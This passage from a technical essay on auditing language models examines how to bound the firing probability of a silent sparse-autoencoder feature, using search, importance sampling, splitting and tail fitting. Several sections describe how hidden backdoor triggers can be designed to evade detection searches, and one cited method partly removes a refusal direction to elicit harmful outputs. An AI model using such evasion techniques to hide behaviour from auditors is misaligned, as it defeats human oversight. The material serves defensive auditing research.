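If F behaves like those units, a search could make it fire even though no realistic text would. Thompson and colleagues' experiments on random directions in Pythia-12B suggest a similar gap between synthetic and natural inputs. EPO reached higher activations than a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile when it could use any text, but the scan did slightly better when EPO was limited to reasonably fluent prompts. Searching for natural text may therefore add less to a scan of a large corpus than EPO's highest activations suggest.

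Strange prompts can still be informative. Cardoso and colleagues asked three people to rate how clearly the prompts showed what a feature responds to. When GCG's prompts activated a feature more strongly than anything in the corpus, the raters mostly found them understandable, even though GCG does not optimize for fluency. Natural examples may be better where they exist. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports an experiment in which synthesized images helped people predict which other images would activate part of a network, but natural images helped more.

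If the search finds a 12-token prompt that makes F fire, the auditor can check whether F still fires when the prompt is placed in ordinary 1,000-token documents. The surrounding text changes the activation vectors, so F may fire on the prompt alone but not in a longer document. The auditor can also write normal sentences that use the prompt's important tokens. If F fires on those sentences, realistic inputs can activate it.

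### Measuring how often the search fails

A search that finds nothing doesn't give the auditor an upper bound on F's firing probability. The rule of three requires prompts drawn independently from the audit distribution, but the search chose each prompt based on earlier results. Ten million failed prompts could all be slight variations on one bad starting point. The failed search also doesn't prove that no firing input exists, because a proof would require limits on F's activation computed from the network's weights.

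However, the auditor can measure how often the same search fails on features that are known to fire. Suppose the auditor runs another three million documents through the model and finds 60 features that never fired on the original 10,000 documents but fired on a few of the new ones. A colleague who hasn't seen the new documents then runs the search on each feature, with the same settings and amount of compute as for F. The search succeeds if it finds any text that makes the feature fire, even if that text doesn't resemble the new documents.

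If the search succeeds on all 60, the upper bound on its miss rate $m$ follows from the same equation as the bound on a silent feature:

$$(1-m)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

With 59 successes, the 95% bound rises to 7.7%, and with 57 it rises to 12.4%. These bounds assume that the auditor drew the 60 features at random from a larger group of similar features, and that nobody adjusted the search after seeing its results on those 60. An auditor who wants to tune the settings should do so on other features first.

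A miss rate still isn't the probability that F can fire. To calculate that, the auditor also needs a prior probability $\pi$ that F can fire, from before the search. After a failed search, Bayes' theorem gives:

$$\Pr(\text{F can fire} \mid \text{search failed}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)}$$

With a miss rate of 4.9%, a failed search lowers a 50% prior that F can fire to about 5%, but lowers a 90% prior only to about 30%. Even a low probability that F can fire doesn't measure how often it fires.

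The calculation also depends on F being similar to the calibration features. They should come from the same SAE, and their highest pre-activations on the original audit set should have been about as far below the threshold as F's. The auditor can check both conditions, but not whether F's activating inputs are equally easy to find. Every calibration feature fired somewhere in three million ordinary documents. If F fires only on much rarer inputs, the search may be far more likely to fail for F than it was for the calibration features.

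An auditor can learn almost nothing from the calibration about deliberately hidden triggers. Natural features often respond by degrees, as the "example" neuron did to "i.e." and to misspellings, so a search can follow small increases in activation toward a stronger input. Someone hiding a trigger can choose one that produces no partial responses. They can also test several candidates against the published search methods and keep one that every method misses. The miss rate for such triggers could be close to 100%, even if the search recovered every natural feature. With a miss rate of 99.9%, a failed search would lower a 50% prior probability of a hidden trigger only to 49.97%.

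Auditors could plant triggers in copies of the model and measure how often the search finds them. This test would be worth doing because a search that misses simple planted triggers shouldn't reassure anyone. But a good result would apply only to triggers of the same design, planted in the same way, and someone hiding a real trigger could use a different design or method.

### Limits that a better search cannot remove

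Wu and Hilton describe a case in which the firing probability is easy to estimate but a firing input is practically impossible to find. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a string of 256 bits that looks random. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but if the output is treated as random, the probability of getting that hash is $2^{-256}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-78}$.

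Even at much larger probabilities, a feature's firing probability can be easy to calculate while a text that makes it fire is hard to find. Suppose a feature fires whenever the first 40 bits of the text's hash are zero. Its firing probability is $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion, and anyone who knows the rule can calculate this without seeing the feature fire. Finding a firing text would still take about a trillion attempts on average, because no text is closer to success than another. Neither gradients nor starting from a text whose hash begins with 39 zeros would help. An auditor who knew only that the search had failed couldn't distinguish this feature from one that never fires.

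The hash model is artificial, but intentional backdoors can be similarly hard to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors.

That result doesn't make every backdoor cryptographically hard to analyze. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on training examples, which tell the model which inputs should trigger the behavior. If training on those examples can teach a model the trigger rule, a defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples can repeat the training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately as the model learned it. An attacker therefore can't install a rule this way that is too hard for the defender to learn.

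Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on one number in a sequence, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85 to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, both sets of models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

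The defender in the proof already has examples of the trigger, but the auditor has no examples of inputs that make F fire. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with an existing search method called Piccolo, on backdoors that needed between one and ten strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the examples that Piccolo helped find were as useful as examples labeled with the true rule. With three to eight, the defender generally needed more examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000. These results are much more encouraging than the password results of Graham and colleagues. However, Piccolo was searching for inputs that produced a fixed response known in advance, and Kaneko measured whether the defender could learn the rule, not whether the search recovered the exact strings. The auditor also has a definite target, F's pre-activation, but nobody will know whether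 it can guide the search until somebody tries it.

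## Importance sampling and multilevel splitting

Importance sampling estimates how often F fires. The auditor draws documents at random from a proposal distribution, chosen so that F fires more often than in the audit distribution, and then corrects the count for the difference between the two distributions. A search can find a text that makes F fire, but it can't show how often F fires because it doesn't choose texts at random.

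### Weights

Let $D(x)$ be the probability of document $x$ in the audit distribution and $q(x)$ its probability in the proposal. The document's weight is $D(x)/q(x)$, so a document that is 50 times as common in the proposal has a weight of 1/50. The method depends on this identity:

$$P_{x\sim D}(\text{firing}) = E_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{firing on } x]\right]$$

The auditor estimates the right-hand side by adding up the weights of the drawn documents on which the feature fired and dividing by the total number of documents drawn. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every document on which the feature fires.

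Suppose 1% of audit documents are code, and a feature fires on 2% of code documents and on nothing else. Its firing probability is 2 in 10,000, so 10,000 audit documents produce two firings on average and have a 14% chance of producing none. If the auditor instead draws half the documents from code, each code document gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and every other document gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A sample of 10,000 then contains about 5,000 code documents and 100 firings. The weights of the firing documents add up to about 2, and dividing by 10,000 gives the same firing probability of 2 in 10,000. The standard error falls from about 71% of the true value to about 10%.

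If the feature fired equally often but never on code, the same proposal would reduce the expected number of firings from two to one, with a weight of 1.98.

### What silence under a proposal proves

Suppose F doesn't fire on any of $n$ independent documents from the proposal. By the rule of three, its firing probability under the proposal is at most $3/n$. To convert this into a bound for the audit distribution, let $A$ be the set of documents that make F fire:

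$$D(A) = \sum_{x\in A}\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x) \;\le\; w_{\max}\cdot q(A) \;\le\; \frac{3\,w_{\max}}{n}, \qquad w_{\max} = \max_{x\in A}\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}$$

The same inequality converts a bound for the audit into one for deployment, but here the proposal replaces the audit. The resulting bound is tighter than $3/n$ only if $w_{\max}$ is below one.

If F fires only on code, $w_{\max}$ is 0.02 in the example, and 10,000 silent documents give a bound of 6 in a million. If F fires elsewhere, $w_{\max}$ is 1.98 and the bound is 5.9 in 10,000, nearly twice what plain sampling gives. An auditor who doesn't know where F fires has to use the larger bound.

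No proposal improves on plain sampling for guaranteed bounds on a feature F that could fire on any document. The probabilities $D(x)$ and $q(x)$ both sum to one over all documents, so a proposal that makes some documents more common must make others less common. Since F might fire on any of them, the auditor has to allow for the largest weight $D(x)/q(x)$ over all documents. That weight is at least one, and it equals one only when the proposal is the audit distribution.

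The bound can be much smaller if the auditor knows where F could fire. Suppose F can fire only inside a region $R$, such as documents that contain code, and $R$ has probability $r$ in the audit distribution. If the auditor samples only from $R$, every document there becomes $1/r$ times as common and has a weight of $r$. If F fires on none of $n$ sampled documents, the bound is $3r/n$. If $r$ is 1 in 10,000, a bound of $10^{-8}$ takes 30,000 documents instead of 300 million.

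The auditor still has to find those 30,000 documents, which means scanning about 300 million if they filter a corpus with a text search. A keyword search takes little compute, and the auditor then runs the network only on the 30,000 documents it finds. For the other 299,970,000, they assume that F can't fire instead of running the network to check. If that assumption is false, no number of documents from $R$ will reveal the mistake.

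We seldom have this kind of knowledge about an unlabeled feature. Saying that F fires only on code, for example, would already give it a broad label. Bounds computed from the network's weights might establish such a region in special cases. Otherwise, finding no activations in $R$ supports a claim only about $R$, which may still be useful if $R$ contains the documents that worry the auditor most.

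Sampling from a mixture limits how much a poorly chosen proposal can weaken the bound. The auditor draws each document from the audit distribution or the special proposal with equal probability. Every document is then at least half as likely to be drawn as under the audit distribution alone, so no weight exceeds 2 and the bound is never worse than $6/n$. Put more simply, about half of the documents are an ordinary audit. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 documents and the special proposal samples only from a region with a probability of 1% under the audit distribution. The bound is then 5.9 in a million if F fires only in that region and 6 in 10,000 if it could fire anywhere.

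### How many samples an estimate needs

A proposal that can't lower the guaranteed bound may still make F fire, and then the weights give an estimate of how often it fires. The number of documents this takes depends on how well the proposal covers the firing documents. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in fairly general conditions the necessary and sufficient number is about the exponential of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the result for rare events. Let $D_A$ be the audit distribution restricted to documents that make F fire, so that $D_A(x) = D(x)/D(A)$. Then:

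$$n \approx \exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(D_A \,\|\, q)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(D_A \,\|\, q) = E_{x \sim D_A}\!\left[\ln \frac{D_A(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

In plain sampling, $q$ equals $D$, so the ratio $D_A(x)/q(x)$ is $1/D(A)$ for every firing document and the formula gives $n \approx 1/D(A)$. For a feature that fires on one document in 100 million, the auditor needs about 100 million documents, enough to expect one firing. Restricting the sample to a region of probability $r$ multiplies the number of documents needed by $r$. If the proposal were $D_A$, the divergence would be zero and one document would be enough. But sampling from $D_A$ would require firing documents, and the weight of each one would be $D(A)$, the number the auditor is trying to find.

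The theorem also limits the error on each side of the threshold. With a sample $e^t$ times larger than the threshold, the average relative error is at most

$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P\big(\ln\tfrac{D_A(x)}{q(x)} > \mathrm{KL} + t/2\big)}$$

where $x$ is a random firing document. Under plain sampling the logarithm is the same for every firing document, so the second term disappears. A sample 10,000 times the threshold then has an average error of at most 10%. This is a loose guarantee, since 10,000 expected firings give a standard error of 1%. With a sample 100 times smaller than the threshold, the theorem allows at most a 10% chance that the estimate reaches the true value, and for plain sampling the actual chance of seeing any firing is about 1%.

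With fewer samples than the required size, a method's estimate can be badly wrong even though it is correct on average. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) constructs quantities for which an undersized sample gives a significant error with high probability. But the auditor can't calculate the required size for F, because the divergence is an average over firing documents and the auditor has none.

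### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on events that were rare enough to be hard to estimate, but whose probabilities could still be checked. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, trained on data from C4 and a collection of Python code. The event occurred when the model gave a chosen target token the highest logit, or score, of any possible next token. The models were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the input.

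Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, with 21 to 34 tokens per input. Four were related to code: hexadecimal strings, capitalized words from Python, Python tokens ending in a colon, and Python tokens beginning with "if". The others were capital letters following "He screamed" or "She screamed", English words, Spanish tokens, and a repetitive pattern in which each word had to start with a given letter. In every distribution, each token was random and independent of the others. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the four code-related distributions and finalized them before testing on the other four, where the results were similar.

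For each model and distribution, they ran $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, although the hexadecimal inputs produced only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model. The lowest measured probabilities are uncertain because a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ would be the top prediction only about four times in $2^{32}$ inputs.

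Each method had a budget of roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) model runs per target token. Plain sampling with that budget has a 0.7% chance of producing a token with a probability of $10^{-7}$ at least once.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes how likely each token is at each position. It gives every token a score for each position and defines the proposal as

$$q_i(x_i) \propto D_i(x_i)\,\exp\big(s_i(x_i)/T\big)$$

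where $D_i$ is the original distribution at position $i$, $s_i$ is the score, and $T$ is a temperature that controls how strongly the scores matter. With $T = 1$, a token with a score of 3 becomes about 20 times as likely, before the method rescales the probabilities to sum to one. ITGIS learns the scores as it goes:

1. Set every score to zero, which makes the proposal equal to the original distribution.
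2. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal and run the model on them.
3. Use the gradient of the target token's logit to score every token at every position, as in a token search, and average these scores over the 256 inputs.
4. Update the scores with a running average that gives recent batches more weight.
5. Add up the weights of the inputs on which the target token won, and divide by 256.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 256 batches, and average the 256 estimates.

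Because ITGIS scores each position separately, it can't favor combinations of tokens. If the model outputs the target token only when the last two input tokens match, ITGIS can make matching pairs common only by favoring particular tokens.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) favors whole inputs instead. Its proposal is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,D(x)\,\exp\big(M_t(x)/T\big)$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the target token's logit and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk that visits each input about as often as $q$ requires:

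1. Start from an input drawn from the original distribution.
2. Pick a random position and compute the gradient of the target logit there.
3. Suggest a replacement token, favoring tokens that are common in the original distribution and that the gradient predicts will raise the logit.
4. Run the model on the changed input and compute the acceptance ratio. This compares $q$ for the new and old inputs and corrects for how likely the method was to suggest the change and its reverse. $Z$ cancels out.
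5. Make the change if the ratio is at least one. Otherwise, make it with a probability equal to the ratio, and keep the old input if not.
6. Repeat, discarding the early steps, when the walk still depends on its starting point.

Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and recorded the next 2,048, which gave $2^{16}$ inputs. They weighted each input $x$ by $Z\exp(-M_t(x)/T)$ and estimated $Z$ from the same inputs.

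The table shows the factor by which the estimates were typically off, calculated from the mean squared errors in log probability that Wu and Hilton report. The baseline uses the same best-fitting estimate for every target token, which is about the best plain sampling can do with this budget.

| Model | Constant baseline | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 13 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 14 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
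| 4 layers | 14 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

ITGIS did worse as the models got deeper, but MHIS didn't. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on interactions between tokens. Errors varied widely around the averages. On the four-layer model, MHIS was typically off by a factor of 2.7 for the repetitive pattern and 9 for Spanish. ITGIS was off by a factor of 13 for hexadecimal strings, hardly better than the baseline's 16.

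These results are useful for estimates, but they make the methods look better than they would be in practice. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, for which the logarithm is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted using the true probabilities of the other target tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that somebody estimating an unknown probability wouldn't have those true values.

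### From output tokens to features

To apply either method to F, the auditor replaces the target logit with F's highest pre-activation in the document. With a ReLU SAE, this makes the problem easier in one respect, because F fires whenever its own pre-activation passes the threshold. A target token has to have a higher logit than 48,261 others, so raising its logit doesn't help if another token's logit rises more. In a TopK SAE, whether F fires also depends on other features, because its pre-activation has to be among the k largest.

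The main obstacle is computing the weight, which requires the auditor to know $D(x)$ at least up to a constant factor. Wu and Hilton could calculate $D(x)$ by multiplying the probabilities of independent tokens, but real documents have no such formula. If the audit distribution draws uniformly from a fixed corpus, every text outside the corpus has probability zero. MHIS can't work in that case, because changing one token almost always produces a text outside the corpus.

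The auditor can still choose among existing documents. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million documents, and a program that uses little compute scores each one by how likely it seems to make F fire. The auditor draws documents in proportion to their scores, runs only those through the network, and computes exact weights from the scores. This works as long as every score is above zero, but somebody has to write the scoring program without knowing what F responds to.

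Alternatively, the auditor can use text generated by a language model as the audit distribution, an extension that Wu and Hilton suggest. The model gives a probability for each token given the earlier ones, and the product of these probabilities is $D(x)$. The estimate then applies only to text generated by that model, and that text may almost never contain a trigger that people use in deployment.

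Importance weights can also become very large when documents are long. Wu and Hilton's inputs had at most 34 tokens, while F's documents have 1,000. If the proposal makes every token in a document 1% less likely, the whole document becomes about 23,000 times less likely, so its weight is about 23,000. A single firing with such a weight can dominate the estimate. To avoid this, the auditor could use the proposal for only a short passage in each document and sample the rest from the audit distribution.

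The auditor would also have to choose the temperature without knowing F's true firing probability. Wu and Hilton chose their temperature using easier target tokens, with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. The auditor can similarly tune the method on features that fire often enough to measure directly, though settings that suit those features may not suit F.

If a run of MHIS finds no activations, the rule of three doesn't apply, because each input in the walk depends on the one before. The rule doesn't apply to a failed token search either.

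### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. Let $z(x)$ be F's highest pre-activation in document $x$, and choose levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, with the last level equal to the firing threshold. Then:

$$P(z \ge L_K) = P(z \ge L_1)\times P(z \ge L_2 \mid z \ge L_1)\times\cdots\times P(z \ge L_K \mid z \ge L_{K-1})$$

The auditor might start with 1,000 random documents and set the first level so that the top 100 pass it. They discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the survivors. They then make many small random changes to each document, rejecting any change that takes it below the level. The changes have to follow the audit distribution, so that the resulting documents resemble a random sample of 1,000 from those above the level. The auditor sets the next level at the new top 100 and repeats the process. If the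 feature fires on 30% of the documents left after seven levels, its estimated probability of firing on a random document is $0.1^7 \times 0.3$, or 3 in 100 million. With 50 changes per document at each level, this takes about 351,000 runs of the model. Plain sampling would take about 33 million documents, on average, to find one firing.

When the text comes from a language model, the auditor can make valid changes without computing $D(x)$. They can cut a document at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and keep the new version if it stays above the level.

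Webb and colleagues introduced splitting to the study of neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They used it to estimate the probability that adding random noise to an input would change the network's classification. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains that this probability is more informative than a yes-or-no answer because it is zero if no allowed input changes the classification and otherwise indicates how likely such an input is.

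Webb and colleagues studied networks with continuous inputs, which the method can change by tiny amounts. Changing a single token can change a text completely, so the method may have trouble moving a population of documents through the space of possible texts. Parulekar and Liu avoid this by splitting on activation vectors instead of texts, but there may be no text that produces those vectors.

Splitting, like a token search, gets no guidance when partial matches to the trigger don't raise the pre-activation. The early levels then select documents whose pre-activations are high for unrelated reasons. The last step is about as improbable as the original event, so the run ends without the feature firing.

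### Random outputs to a fixed prompt

Two methods from 2026 apply to large language models, but they fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random response will be harmful. The text determines F's activation, so the randomness has to come from the text. The methods can be used for F only if the auditor defines the audit distribution as text that a model generates.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used an altered copy of the model as the proposal. For harmful requests, they found an activation direction associated with refusal and partly removed it, which made the copy more likely to comply. Both versions of the model give a probability for every token, so the weight of a response is easy to compute.

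A copy that differs too much from the original produces responses with extreme weights. Angell and colleagues limited this by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They chose the settings using 10% of the requests. Their estimated harm probabilities agreed with those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$.

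Their mixture doesn't give the $6/n$ guarantee because it mixes the models at every token instead of choosing one model for the whole response. With equal shares, each token is at least half as likely under the mixture as under the original model, so it can multiply the weight by at most 2. Over 1,000 tokens, the mixture itself therefore limits the weight only to $2^{1000}$, about $10^{301}$.

The comparison with plain sampling also omits the cases most like F. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 plain responses contained nothing harmful, since those gave no positive estimate to compare with. Some of their estimates are far too small for them to check, such as a probability of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of that request, the highest estimate was $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. Even if the first estimate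 is right, it would be a poor guide to how likely a harmful response is when users phrase the request in their own words.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a splitting method from physics. It draws every token from the original model and changes only which partial responses get more continuations:

1. Start $N$ empty responses, each with a weight of $1/N$.
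2. Extend each one by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial responses into bins by how likely they seem to become harmful.
4. Give each bin about the same number of responses, copying some and dropping others at random in proportion to their weights. Divide the bin's total weight equally among the responses it now has.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

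Suppose 95 of 100 partial responses are in a dull bin and 5 are in a promising one. After step 4, each bin has 50 responses. Each response has a weight of 0.019 in the dull bin and 0.001 in the promising bin, so the bins' total weights are still 0.95 and 0.05. Because these totals don't change, the estimate is correct on average however the bins are drawn. An auditor could sort partial responses into bins by F's highest pre-activation so far, without computing the probability of any text.

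The gain in efficiency depends on how the bins are defined. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. With bins based first on the model's internal activations and later on a toxicity score, the method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. With bins based on the toxicity score alone, it was less than half as efficient, probably because the beginning of a story rarely shows how it will end. Even with the best bins, estimates from separate runs varied by more than the probability being estimated, so a single run would be hard to trust.

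They also tested the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses per run. The method's average estimates for three categories of harmful request were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high. The Weighted Ensemble's errors were 14%, 16% and 26%. The test was run by the makers of a rival method, on events with probabilities between 0.25% and 4%, where plain sampling already does fairly well. Still, it suggests that a saving of 10 to 20 times may not carry over to other settings.

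### Small, stable and wrong

All these methods can miss part of the set of firing documents, and their output may look perfectly healthy when they do. Suppose a feature fires on two kinds of document:

| | Audit probability | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a certain error | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
| A certain kind of contract | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |

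The true firing probability is 1.01 in 10,000, nearly all of it from contracts. Among 10,000 documents from the proposal, about 100 contain the code error and make the feature fire. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or 1 in a million, which is about 100 times too low. Its apparent standard error is still 10%, and repeating the run gives nearly the same answer.

About one run in a thousand includes a contract, and its weight of 1,000 raises the estimate to roughly 10%, a thousand times too high. These rare runs make the method correct on average. Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives a required sample of about 8 million documents for this proposal, compared with about 10,000 for plain sampling.

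If the feature fired only on contracts, 99.9% of runs would return exactly zero. Such zeros occur in practice. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, 25 of 10,000 plain responses to requests about illegal goods were harmful, a rate of 0.25%. Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, an earlier method that learns a proposal, returned zero in all five runs of 1,024 responses, although a plain sample of that size has about an 8% chance of containing no harmful response. Because the five estimates were identical, their spread did not reveal the error. Parulekar and Liu likewise found that ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest target tokens.

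Common diagnostics, such as effective sample size, don't detect the problem. Effective sample size falls when a few weights dominate, so a low value indicates an unreliable estimate. But it is calculated only from the sampled documents, so it can be high even when they include no activations. When Liu and colleagues assigned partial stories to bins at random, their method had the highest effective sample size in the comparison, 4,085, but returned zero in 91% of runs.

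Changing the threshold after sampling can also leave a region that the samples miss. Liu and colleagues ran several methods with a toxicity threshold of 5, then reused the same responses to estimate how often the score reached 3. Plain sampling gave 2.89 in 10,000, and the Weighted Ensemble with better bins gave about 2.9, but the two methods that concentrated on the original event gave only 1.13 and 1.21. An auditor who lowers F's firing threshold should therefore draw new documents from a proposal designed for the new threshold.

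The auditor can check the average weight over all the documents drawn, including those that didn't make F fire. If the proposal covers the whole audit distribution, this average should be close to 1. If contracts make up 5% of audit documents and almost never appear under the proposal, the average will usually be about 0.95. But in the example, the contracts that matter are 1 document in 10,000, so a proposal that misses them lowers the average to 0.9999, and the auditor couldn't distinguish that drop from chance variation.

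A half-and-half mixture with the audit distribution is a better safeguard because it would limit every contract's weight to at most 2. About 5,000 of the 10,000 documents would come from the audit distribution, with a 39% chance of including at least one of the contracts that make F fire. If F never fires on such a sample, the estimate is zero, but the auditor can only defend an upper bound of 6 in 10,000.

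## Extrapolating from activation values below the threshold

F never fired in the audit, but it had a pre-activation at every token, and some documents brought it closer to the threshold than others. If high values become rarer in a regular way as they approach the threshold, the auditor can extrapolate the pattern to estimate how often a document would make F fire. The audit already produced these values, so the estimate requires no new documents and no text that makes F fire.

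### Fitting a tail

Let $z$ be F's highest pre-activation in a document. The auditor picks a high level $u$ that few documents exceed and measures how far above $u$ each of those documents goes. A standard result in extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the chance of floods higher than any on record, is that for a wide class of distributions these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution once $u$ is high enough:

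$$P(z > u + y \mid z > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the tail falls at first, and the shape $\xi$ sets how it falls further out. When $\xi = 0$, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential tail. The tail falls more slowly than an exponential if $\xi$ is positive, and ends at $u + \sigma/|\xi|$ if $\xi$ is negative.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 documents exceed $u$, the fitted scale is 0.5, and the firing threshold is 7 above $u$. The estimated firing probability is 0.01, the share of documents above $u$, times the tail at $y = 7$:

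| Shape | Estimated firing probability |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 (the tail stops 5 above $u$) |
| 0 | $8.3 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 0.1 | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 0.2 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |

With 100 excesses, the standard error of the shape is about 0.1. If the best fit is zero, every row of the table is within two standard errors, so the data are compatible both with a feature that can't fire and with one that fires on 1 document in 80,000. When the fitted shape is too high, the fitted scale is usually too low, which narrows the range of estimates a little. A shape of 0.1 with a scale of 0.45 gives $8.4 \times 10^{-7}$, still a hundred times the figure for a shape of zero.

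The estimate is so sensitive because most of the distance from $u$ to the threshold contains no data. Under an exponential tail, the highest of the 100 excesses would be about 2.6 on average, so the estimate depends on the formula alone for the remaining 4.4. Adding documents narrows the range slowly. To reduce the standard error of the shape to 0.01, the auditor needs 10,000 excesses, or a million documents at the same $u$. Shape values within two standard errors of zero then give estimates from 7 in 10 billion to 4 in 100 million. A lower $u$ would yield more excesses from the existing documents, but the fit would then include ordinary values, for which the Pareto form may not hold.

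There are finitely many texts of 1,000 tokens, so F has a highest possible pre-activation and the formula can't be exactly right. A smooth curve is a reasonable approximation where many different texts contribute to each stretch of the tail, but the fit doesn't show where this stops being true.

### Forecasts from the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of extrapolation on Claude models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows some harmful behavior. They wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of queries from a sample of a few hundred. Like F's pre-activation, elicitation probability is a continuous number that can vary between inputs even when the event has never occurred.

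Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. A probability of 0.001 becomes −1.9, and 0.5 becomes 0.4.
2. Take the ten highest scores.
3. For each of these, compute the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to higher scores.

A straight line on this plot corresponds to an exponential tail, so the method is equivalent to a generalized Pareto fit with the shape fixed at zero. Fixing the shape avoids the error of estimating it but requires assuming that the tail is exponential. As intuition for this assumption, Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with the regular way a model's prediction error falls during training, but an auditor has no similar argument for F.

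For the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because a single run of the model gives it exactly. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, while a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

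The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. An auditor who applies the method to a single feature risks a large error.

In a second test, which is closer to the problem of F, Jones and colleagues forecast the fraction of all queries above a threshold so high that fewer than one was expected to exceed it in the evaluation set. The extrapolated line was typically off by a factor of 6 and the baseline by a factor of about 4,500. The baseline also got worse with more data, probably because its fit depends mainly on ordinary queries, which then determine the shape of the tail. The same would happen with F if its tail were exponential. A normal distribution with the same top 1% point and the same average excess over $u$ gives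 a firing probability of $8 \times 10^{-13}$, about one ten-thousandth of the exponential figure.

The estimate for F is probably less accurate than those in the tests. A logarithmic error is undefined when the true frequency is zero, so the factor of 6 presumably covers only cases in which some query crossed the threshold. The deployments in these tests were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets, while an estimate of $8 \times 10^{-9}$ from 10,000 documents extrapolates by a factor of more than 10,000. The estimate also uses only the ten highest values. Even if F's tail were exponential, an estimate of its scale from ten values would have a standard error of about a third of the scale. Changing the scale by one standard error in either direction gives firing probabilities of 4 in 100 billion and 1.4 in 10 million. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to the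 evaluation set, and they didn't study deployments whose queries differ in kind from those in the evaluation set.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed harmful sentences with their importance-sampling estimates of how often a random response is harmful. They estimated this risk for 7,725 paraphrased requests and randomly assigned 30% to evaluation and 70% to deployment. They then predicted the chance that at least one of $n$ unseen requests would exceed a given risk, which is $1 - s^n$ if a share $s$ of requests stays below that risk. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. The deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and the requests were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, so a random split would put versions of nearly every original in both sets.

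### Recombining activations

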